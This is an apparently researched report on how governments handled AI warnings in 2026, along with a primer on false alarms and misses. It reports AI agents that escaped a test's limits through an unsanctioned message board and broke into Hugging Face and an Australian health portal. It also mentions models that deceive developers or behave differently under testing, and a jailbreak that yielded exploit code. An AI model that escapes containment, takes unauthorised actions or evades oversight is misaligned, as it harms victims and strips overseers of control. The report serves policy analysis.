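# Government responses to AI warnings, and how to measure false alarms and misses for rare events

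## What an AI warning is and the four ways it can turn out

An AI warning is a message to someone who can act on it that a harmful event involving an AI system, or a dangerous ability in one, is present or likely. In 2026 governments received these warnings from the companies that build the most capable models, from worried staff at those companies, and from their own testing institutes and intelligence services. An official who gets a warning seldom knows at the time whether it is true. Acting on a false warning wastes money and damages credibility, and failing to act on a true one can do far more harm. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts have dealt with this problem for much longer than anyone in AI has, and most of the tools for measuring the accuracy of warnings come from their fields.

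Even in those older fields, the word "warning" is used loosely. Researchers at University College London observed in Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* that it has no common definition and perhaps doesn't need one. But counting false warnings requires a definition, because the count depends on what qualifies as a warning.

### Warnings, incidents and near misses

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told governments and company leaders that AI models capable of overwhelming their cyber defences were months away, and urged them to "act now" (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). This was a full warning, with a danger, an audience and a request, but not a very informative one. The three-page statement mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching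 faulty software quickly (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*).

A capability warning is a warning that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave one when it said that its Mythos model was extremely adept at finding security flaws. That warning could be true and important even if nobody had used the model in an attack.

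An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or to an unauthorised action. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group with links to China, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Because unauthorised actions count, agents that break into a system without permission, as OpenAI's did at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, have caused an incident even if the victim loses nothing of value.

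A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because someone intervened or by luck. Security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in to services. Gomez and colleagues call this a strong near miss. They rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a scale that ends at 5 (catastrophic), and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5. By that rating some harm did occur, so there is no sharp line between a near miss and an incident.

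Lawmakers and record-keepers differ on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm. It puts near misses under "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The public AI Incident Database includes both harm and "near harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these definitions with the new laws and found the laws narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", which means harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also covers mostly actual harm, but it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round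 the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The definition used determines which events are counted. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a locked backup prevents it. The AI Incident Database could list the event, the OECD would class it as a hazard, and the company would not have to report it under the EU's definition.

Forecasts and incident reports resemble warnings. A forecast says how likely something is but need not ask anyone to act, as when a meteorologist puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. The Five Eyes agencies made a forecast when they wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and turned it into a warning by asking leaders to act. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, but it can also help prevent further harm, since a fault in a model that thousands of firms use can recur at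 any of them. The short legal deadlines for reporting suggest that this is part of the purpose. Under the EU Act, a company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death and 15 days otherwise. SB 53 allows 15 days in general and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### From danger to response

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats to national security, divides the path from danger to response into detection, escalation and response. Dividing it further into six steps makes failures easier to locate: someone detects the danger, that person or company reports it, and an official with some responsibility for the matter receives the report, believes it, decides what to do, and acts. If any one of these steps fails, the harm occurs, there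 is a record somewhere that a person knew, and the public hears that somebody ignored the warning.

The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia shows how misleading that story can be. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection identified a teenager's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI judged that the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and banned the account. Police suspect the account's holder of killing eight people in February 2026. OpenAI contacted the police after the shootings. Lawsuits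 now claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Whatever the courts find, the police could not have ignored OpenAI's warning, because OpenAI had not sent them one. Detection worked and the chain broke at the reporting link. (The danger here came from a person and not from a model, and Gomez and colleagues, who ran ten cases through a trial set of criteria for international escalation, discarded this one because AI had no part in causing the deaths. The links are the same either way.)

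The other links, including detection and reporting, also have weaknesses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely keep such records. They also cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Reporting laws can also leave gaps. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning is much less useful.

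Receipt depends on having an address to write to and someone there who passes the message on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have an official channel for AI incidents, formal arrangements for sharing reports among institutions, and published records of reports that officials received or handled. Officials may also receive a warning and not believe it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human oversight should set off an emergency response, so an official who believes a warning may still not know whether it is time to act. They also caution that action can come too late, because containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

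Suppose that each of the six links holds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Of every 100 real dangers, about 47 would lead to no effective response, and in about 27 of those 47 cases no official would have received a warning. These numbers are invented and real links are surely not independent, but other choices also show that a chain can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable, and that many of the failures happen before a warning reaches any official.

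Christoph Meyer argued in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that delays like the slow response to Covid-19 are not necessarily the fault of decision-makers alone. In his view, expert warners do better when they understand the world policymakers work in, spell out the consequences they expect and recommend something an official can do.

### Who warns, and what they can see

Developers see the most because they hold the records of what users typed and what agents did, and they test models before release. But they see little of what happens outside their systems, and Gomez and colleagues add that developers have the least institutional incentive to report.

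Government institutes get access to unreleased models by working with the developers. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). In mid-2026 its American counterpart was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose scientists were examining unreleased models from several large companies, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. By 12 October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer check its findings.

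Intelligence agencies see what hostile states do with AI, and sometimes they get access to the models too. US agencies had early access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber ops in months*. Agencies also have a different kind of evidence from developers. Gomez and colleagues describe a set of influence campaigns, linked to Russian military intelligence, that intelligence analysis, journalism and media audits uncovered. They judge that even pooling all the developers' data would not have revealed the pattern.

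Outside researchers see released products and public reports. That was enough to find the Moltbook database, but it is often not enough to explain why an agent misbehaved, because public incident databases usually lack the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

Employees see unreleased models and the internal disputes about them. In November 2026 the news site Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were clashing with executives over models that had proved very hard to control in tests. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) reports that some staff wanted training to stop, while others believed the companies could bring the models under control. An official reading such an account has a warning from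 people close to the evidence, but cannot question them or see what they saw.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a warning was issued and whether the danger was real. A hit is a real danger that was warned about, and a miss is a real danger that was not. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was not real. A correct rejection is when there was no danger and no warning. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* classifies flood alarms this way, and notes that a perfect system would produce only hits and correct rejections.

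Imagine an agency that examines 200 new models for some dangerous capability. Ten of them have it. The agency warns about 27 models, with these results:

| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 19 false alarms | 27 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 171 correct rejections | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Three rates summarise the table. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that drew a warning (8 out of 10, or 80 per cent). The false-alarm rate is the share of non-dangers that drew a warning (19 out of 190, or 10 per cent). The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false (19 out of 27, or 70 per cent).

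The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio are easy to confuse because their names are similar and both count the same 19 false alarms. The rate divides them by the number of harmless models, and the ratio divides them by the number of warnings. There are many more harmless models than warnings, so the rate is much lower. A critic of this agency could truthfully complain that 70 per cent of its warnings were wrong, and its director could truthfully reply that it had wrongly warned about only 10 per cent of harmless models. Meteorologists often avoid the confusion by calling the false-alarm rate the "probability of false detection", a synonym that EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* also gives. Even specialists make mistakes here. A *Corrigendum* (2009) entitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" clarified two points in an earlier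 work by the same researchers, including that they had laid out the two-by-two table the reverse of the standard way.

### Why caution alone cannot reduce both errors

The imaginary agency might try to do better by being more careful. It has to choose what to be careful about. Its evidence on each model is stronger or weaker, and it must fix an alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which it issues a warning. Some harmless models look alarming, and some dangerous ones look mild, perhaps because they behave differently when someone is testing them. As long as the two groups overlap, moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Here are the same 200 models under three thresholds:

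| The agency warns if the evidence is at least | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 9 | 1 | 50 | 90% | 26% | 85% |
| Strong | 8 | 2 | 19 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Very strong | 5 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 2% | 44% |

The agency has the same information in the first row as in the third. A director will lower the threshold after a miss and raise it after a false alarm. Lowering it makes misses rarer but false alarms more common, and raising it does the reverse. An agency that warned about every model would miss nothing but raise 190 false alarms, while one that never warned would raise none but miss all ten dangerous models. The agency can reduce both errors at once only if its evidence improves, for example through a test that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, the mathematics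 of this trade-off, measures the quality of the evidence separately from the choice of threshold.

OpenAI's rule for calling the police is an alarm threshold of this kind. Without the word "imminent", the rule might have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, along with an unknown number of accounts whose owners would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues point out that escalation becomes meaningless if a standing condition like this always triggers it, but that a serious harm stays invisible if the condition never does. They propose sounding the alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of such cases changes abnormally, and concede that this first requires a reliable baseline, which the small number of recorded AI incidents does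 not yet provide.

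## How governments responded to AI warnings in 2026

Governments had to respond to warnings in 2026 without such a baseline. From June to December they mostly issued public statements and told organisations to strengthen their computer systems. Lawmakers and regulators opened several inquiries. New obligations on the companies that build the models were much rarer, and by the end of November the British and American leaders publicly disagreed about whether such obligations were needed.

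### The Five Eyes statement, 22 June

The heads of six cyber-security agencies, two of them American, signed the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). Their claim was vaguer than the headlines suggested. Regan, reporting for CNN, described coming attacks that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses, but the agencies wrote only that they expected frontier models (the most capable ones) to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. They gave no probability and named no event that would show whether they had been right. According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, they also cited no secret intelligence for the timeline.

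The document that gave the warning also set out the governments' response. The agencies asked boards to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, deal with old, unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They conceded that none of this was new. The advice is reasonable even though the forecast is uncertain, because a patched system is also safer against ordinary hackers. But it left all the work to the recipients, and Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses, which have invested least, would be "like sitting ducks".

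The US government had gone much further earlier in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and that they reached the platform's production database. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. By then the basic facts were hardly in dispute, but officials still did not know how likely a repeat was, or whether they would learn of the next one under existing rules.

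In August, Britain's authority on cyber defence, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a statement from its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. He said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough, and called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He also recommended the agency's existing guidance on security fundamentals.

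On 4 September, 50 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She asked for a reply within two weeks.

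Two American inquiries became public in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in the week to 11 September, Axios reported. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so its investigation should not be counted as a second response to the breach. An inquiry can establish facts and lead to new rules, but opening one does not change what a developer may do.

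### The Australian Medicare portal, 18 June to 10 September

Australia's government learned on 10 September of an intrusion into the portal of Medicare, its public health-insurance scheme. The intrusion dated from 18 June, 84 days earlier. Tech.eu lists the Australian government among the organisations against which OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions.

The whole Hugging Face affair, from the break-in to OpenAI's finding, happened within those 84 days, as did the NCSC's statement and Onwurah's letter. In August and early September, while British officials were working out what the Hugging Face intrusion by AI agents meant, the Australian government had not yet received a report of an earlier intrusion into its own portal.

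The case also complicates any measure of how fast governments respond, because the result depends on whether the count starts at the event or when the report arrives. Australia could not have responded sooner than 84 days after the event, but a ministry that acts on a report the day it arrives has a perfect record if measured from that day.

### The British measures of 12 October

A month after Australia received its report, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like Australia's healthcare breach. His forecast was much more confident than the Five Eyes' earlier one, but he gave no date.

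The measures Narayan announced were more tentative. The government planned to build on two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Ministers would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and AISI would study how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also told developers to listen when their scientists warn of severe dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they can't control.

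Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the package contained almost no firm commitments, since the government said only that it would "consider", "explore" and "look at" things. "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," she told IT Pro. She added that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services.

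Her objection is a fair reading of the October text, and a later description of the bill partly supports it. On 1 December, the government said in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It named essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It did not mention a duty on the developer of a model that carries out an attack.

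According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI. By 12 October, AISI again had access to major American models before their release. That access seems to depend on the companies' goodwill and on cooperation with Washington, since none of the measures announced that day would guarantee it.

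### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, 26 to 30 November

On 3 November, the NCSC forecast that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That month it also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers were connecting AI models to ordinary hacking tools, so that the model could plan a step, read the result and adjust the next attempt. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, but they were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

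On the night of Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people, detected an incident and took services offline. On Saturday it confirmed that this was a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. On Monday, less than four days after detection, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI.

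*Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government's statements varied in how certain they were that AI was used. Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack enabled by AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming the use of AI. His office went back to "suggested", and the work and pensions secretary said that his department "believed" it. Nobody named a suspect, the agency that made the assessment, or the AI tools involved.

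Speed is evidence of AI involvement, since an AI agent can try more things in an hour than a person can. But it is weak evidence by itself, because conventional automated tools are fast too. The government may have had better evidence than it published, but what it published justified Burnham's first wording and not his second. According to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, Canada made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and neither government had shown how AI was involved.

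Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review at the department and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. All three would also make sense after an attack by people without AI. Martin could not tell how the urgent investigation differed from the normal procedure after such an incident. He added that in January the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed, and that it could not meet its target of securing all government bodies against known weaknesses by 2030. A separate plan for the wider economy had been delayed repeatedly and was now due on 9 December.

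### The AISI letter, 29 November

Burnham brought a second, much broader warning to the same committee. The directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the day before. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

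The mechanism that worried them is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a better one without human involvement and that one develops the next. Inc. Russia summarised the evidence:

- At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of research tasks in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agent work equivalent to nearly six eight-hour days every day, about twelve times as much as at the start of the year.
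- Neither figure describes full automation, and Anthropic had recorded no case in which AI developed a new model entirely by itself.

The directors argued that partial automation is already dangerous. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and errors those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models.

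AISI's own tests support this. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five. Over a year, tasks become about 2.8 times as long at the older rate and more than five times as long if they double every five months.

The letter also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and so could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the statistics came from the developers' internal assessments, which outsiders cannot easily check.

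Some of that doubt disappeared as people repeated the warning. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to the committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the Associated Press report on WSOC-TV, the institute believes the claim "though is not certain", which is true of almost any forecast. Burnham himself was less cautious than the directors when he said the world was at a "tipping point".

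The government published the letter within a day of its date and announced its response just as quickly. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to put AI first on the agenda when Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI useful to the public and away from people who would misuse it. AISI was to publish draft standards within weeks, but Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary. Leaders might agree the compact at their summit in November 2027, almost a year after the letter, which described a trend measured in months. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

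### The American cryptography statement, 2 December

Also on 30 November, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found a new theoretical way to attack lattice problems, which are mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Some post-quantum encryption methods rely on them. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption now in use. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for current security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices.

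Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

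The two statements are compatible, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) took them as a disagreement between American agencies. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. If a file must stay secret for twenty years and someone breaks its encryption in ten, a copy stolen today is already a loss, even though nobody can read it yet. The threat can therefore be serious now without being immediate in the sense of putting anyone's bank account at risk this week.

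More seriously, the agencies did not say which cryptographic systems were affected or what the discoveries were. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies had Anthropic's research in mind. There is reason to doubt that they did, because Anthropic's result concerns the new methods, which the NSA was urging everyone to adopt, and the NSA had left the lattice standards unchanged. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several older methods that the government does not approve, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies rely on, but it did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

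Outsiders had little basis for judging the warnings except the reputations of the people who gave them. Arab News reported that Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm had been briefed, called it "a big deal" and said he couldn't yet give all the details. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that independent experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but recommended the upgrade anyway. A mathematician who has worked on cryptography told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

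Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the American guidance the same day. The European Commission shared the NSA's concern and pointed to an existing plan to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Britain said there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption and told the public to keep devices up to date.

The joint statement set no new deadlines, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). An executive order that President Trump signed in June had already set some. The most important systems must change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and federal agencies must finish the move by 2035. So the December warning mainly added urgency to work that was already under way and behind schedule. Kobie cites an estimate that only 27 per cent of companies will have the necessary protection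 in time.

### The laws that require reports

Hugging Face chose to disclose its breach, and Anthropic chose to show its cryptography results to the US government before publishing them. Reporting laws are meant to make governments less dependent on such choices. Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States set deadlines for AI developers:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | In effect |
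|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The national market-surveillance authority | With the rules on high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
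| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models, including a serious cyber breach such as the theft of its weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Underlying legal duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident: mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
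| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 also covers incident reports. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires a developer that does not sign the code to report serious incidents without undue delay and to show by other means that it complies.

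These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. In a case like the Medicare portal, a 15-day limit would shorten only the part of the 84 days after the developer found out. If it found out on day 80, a report on day 84 would be on time.

The reporting triggers fit the events of 2026 rather badly. The AI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face caused no deaths or power outages. The EU code is the only one of the four with a separate deadline for cyber breaches, and the intrusion might well count as one. In California, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agents' conduct met the test for deceiving their own developer, which is an odd condition for reporting a break-in at another company.

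The table has no deadlines for capability warnings, which governments receive by slower routes. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks when they bring the model to market. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries are valuable because the AISI letter warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

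Public counts of reports are scarce. California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. The closest Britain has to a count is Burnham's remark that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no figures, so November's total could have been seven reports against six, or 700 against 600. Some of the rise could also have come from victims who began looking for AI after the NCSC told them to expect it.

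### Which responses were common

Sorted by kind, the responses look like this:

| Kind of response | Examples from 2026 | Did it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Five Eyes in June, the NCSC in August, Burnham in November, the US agencies in December | No |
| Hardening of defences | British pilots that fixed over 1,000 weaknesses; NSA guidance on encryption | No, it fell on those who run the systems |
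| Inquiry | Hawley and the Federal Trade Commission; Onwurah's questions; the reviews after the DWP attack | Not by itself |
| Reporting duty | EU and Californian rules in force, New York's due in January, a British bill on cyberattacks | Yes in the EU and California; not in the British bill as the government described it |
| Restriction | The June order to Anthropic | Yes |
| Diplomacy | The proposed Manchester Compact | No |

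Statements and hardening were by far the most common responses. A government can issue a statement in a day without new powers, and it can harden its own systems without anyone's consent. Both are easy to defend if the warning turns out to be wrong. Inquiries were the next most common, usually after something had already gone wrong. The June order was the only restriction on a model among these cases, although developers sometimes restrained themselves. Anthropic, for example, said on 30 November that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

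Hardening is an underrated response. If most AI-assisted attacks exploit old weaknesses, as the NCSC says, then fixing those weaknesses stops many attacks, whoever is behind them. But it does nothing about the danger described in the AISI letter, because patching a hospital's computers doesn't affect how well Anthropic or OpenAI oversees a model inside its own laboratory.

### The case for guardrails and the case against

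Burnham's case for the British government is that elected governments must shape AI's future, and that people must always be able to see when a system is going wrong and step in. If the AISI directors are right, governments that wait for proof may have weaker means of control by the time they act. In October, Narayan added that other countries develop much of the technology that Britain's economy, public services and security will depend on, and that if the British state can't meaningfully control it, British voters can't either. Both arguments support international rules, because Britain can't set standards for American laboratories by itself.

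Britain's Budget supported this position with another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The position's weakness is that little of it is binding yet. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because laboratories are unlikely to open up voluntarily. So far, the government has offered them AISI's help with evaluations and asked them to be open.

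In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration treats winning the AI race against China as a top priority for both national security and the economy. A serious argument for this position is that if China refused to observe international limits, or could break them undetected, the limits would slow the countries that kept them and give China the advantage. An American lead also means that American agencies are among the first to hear of a dangerous discovery. On this view, a government should avoid binding itself in advance, work closely with the companies, and use executive power when a particular danger appears.

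The administration can point to cases where that worked without the need for a treaty or new statute. The June order shows that it will restrict a model quickly when it sees a reason to. In the cryptography case, companies took their discoveries to the government, agencies and companies assessed them together, and the public received advice it could act on while the details stayed secret. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, told CBS News that the laboratories had disclosed responsibly and the government had moved fast.

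But this approach depends on developers coming forward and officials judging well in private. After the June order, dozens of security researchers and executives signed an open letter asking the administration for an open, scientific and transparent way to assess AI risks. The government also needs experts who can check what companies tell it, but the American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to WSOC-TV.

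The British position deals better with dangers that a developer has reason to play down or has not noticed, because voluntary disclosure fails in those cases. The American position has the advantage of speed, and it takes account of the risk that a compact without China might restrain only its signatories. The two governments' actions have differed less than their leaders' speeches. Both spent the autumn urging organisations to repair their defences, and both relied on companies to let them examine unreleased models. State legislatures, which neither leader controls, impose the strongest duties on American developers to report incidents.

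## When a warning counts as false, and when as missed

The June order against Anthropic shows how hard it can be to say whether a warning was right. The company and the government agree on most of what happened, but one treats the warning as a false alarm and the other as a danger that Anthropic refused to deal with. They disagree mainly because they are judging different claims. Nobody can put a warning into one of the four cells of the two-by-two table until they have settled four things:

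- The claim: what exactly did the warner say was present or likely?
- The deadline: by when must it happen for the warning to be right?
- The baseline: more dangerous than what?
- The counterfactual: what would have happened if nobody had responded?

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two differ in their safeguards, especially the classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

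Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to sources familiar with Amazon cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

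Amazon has said little publicly. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It isn't certain who started the exchange, because Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon.

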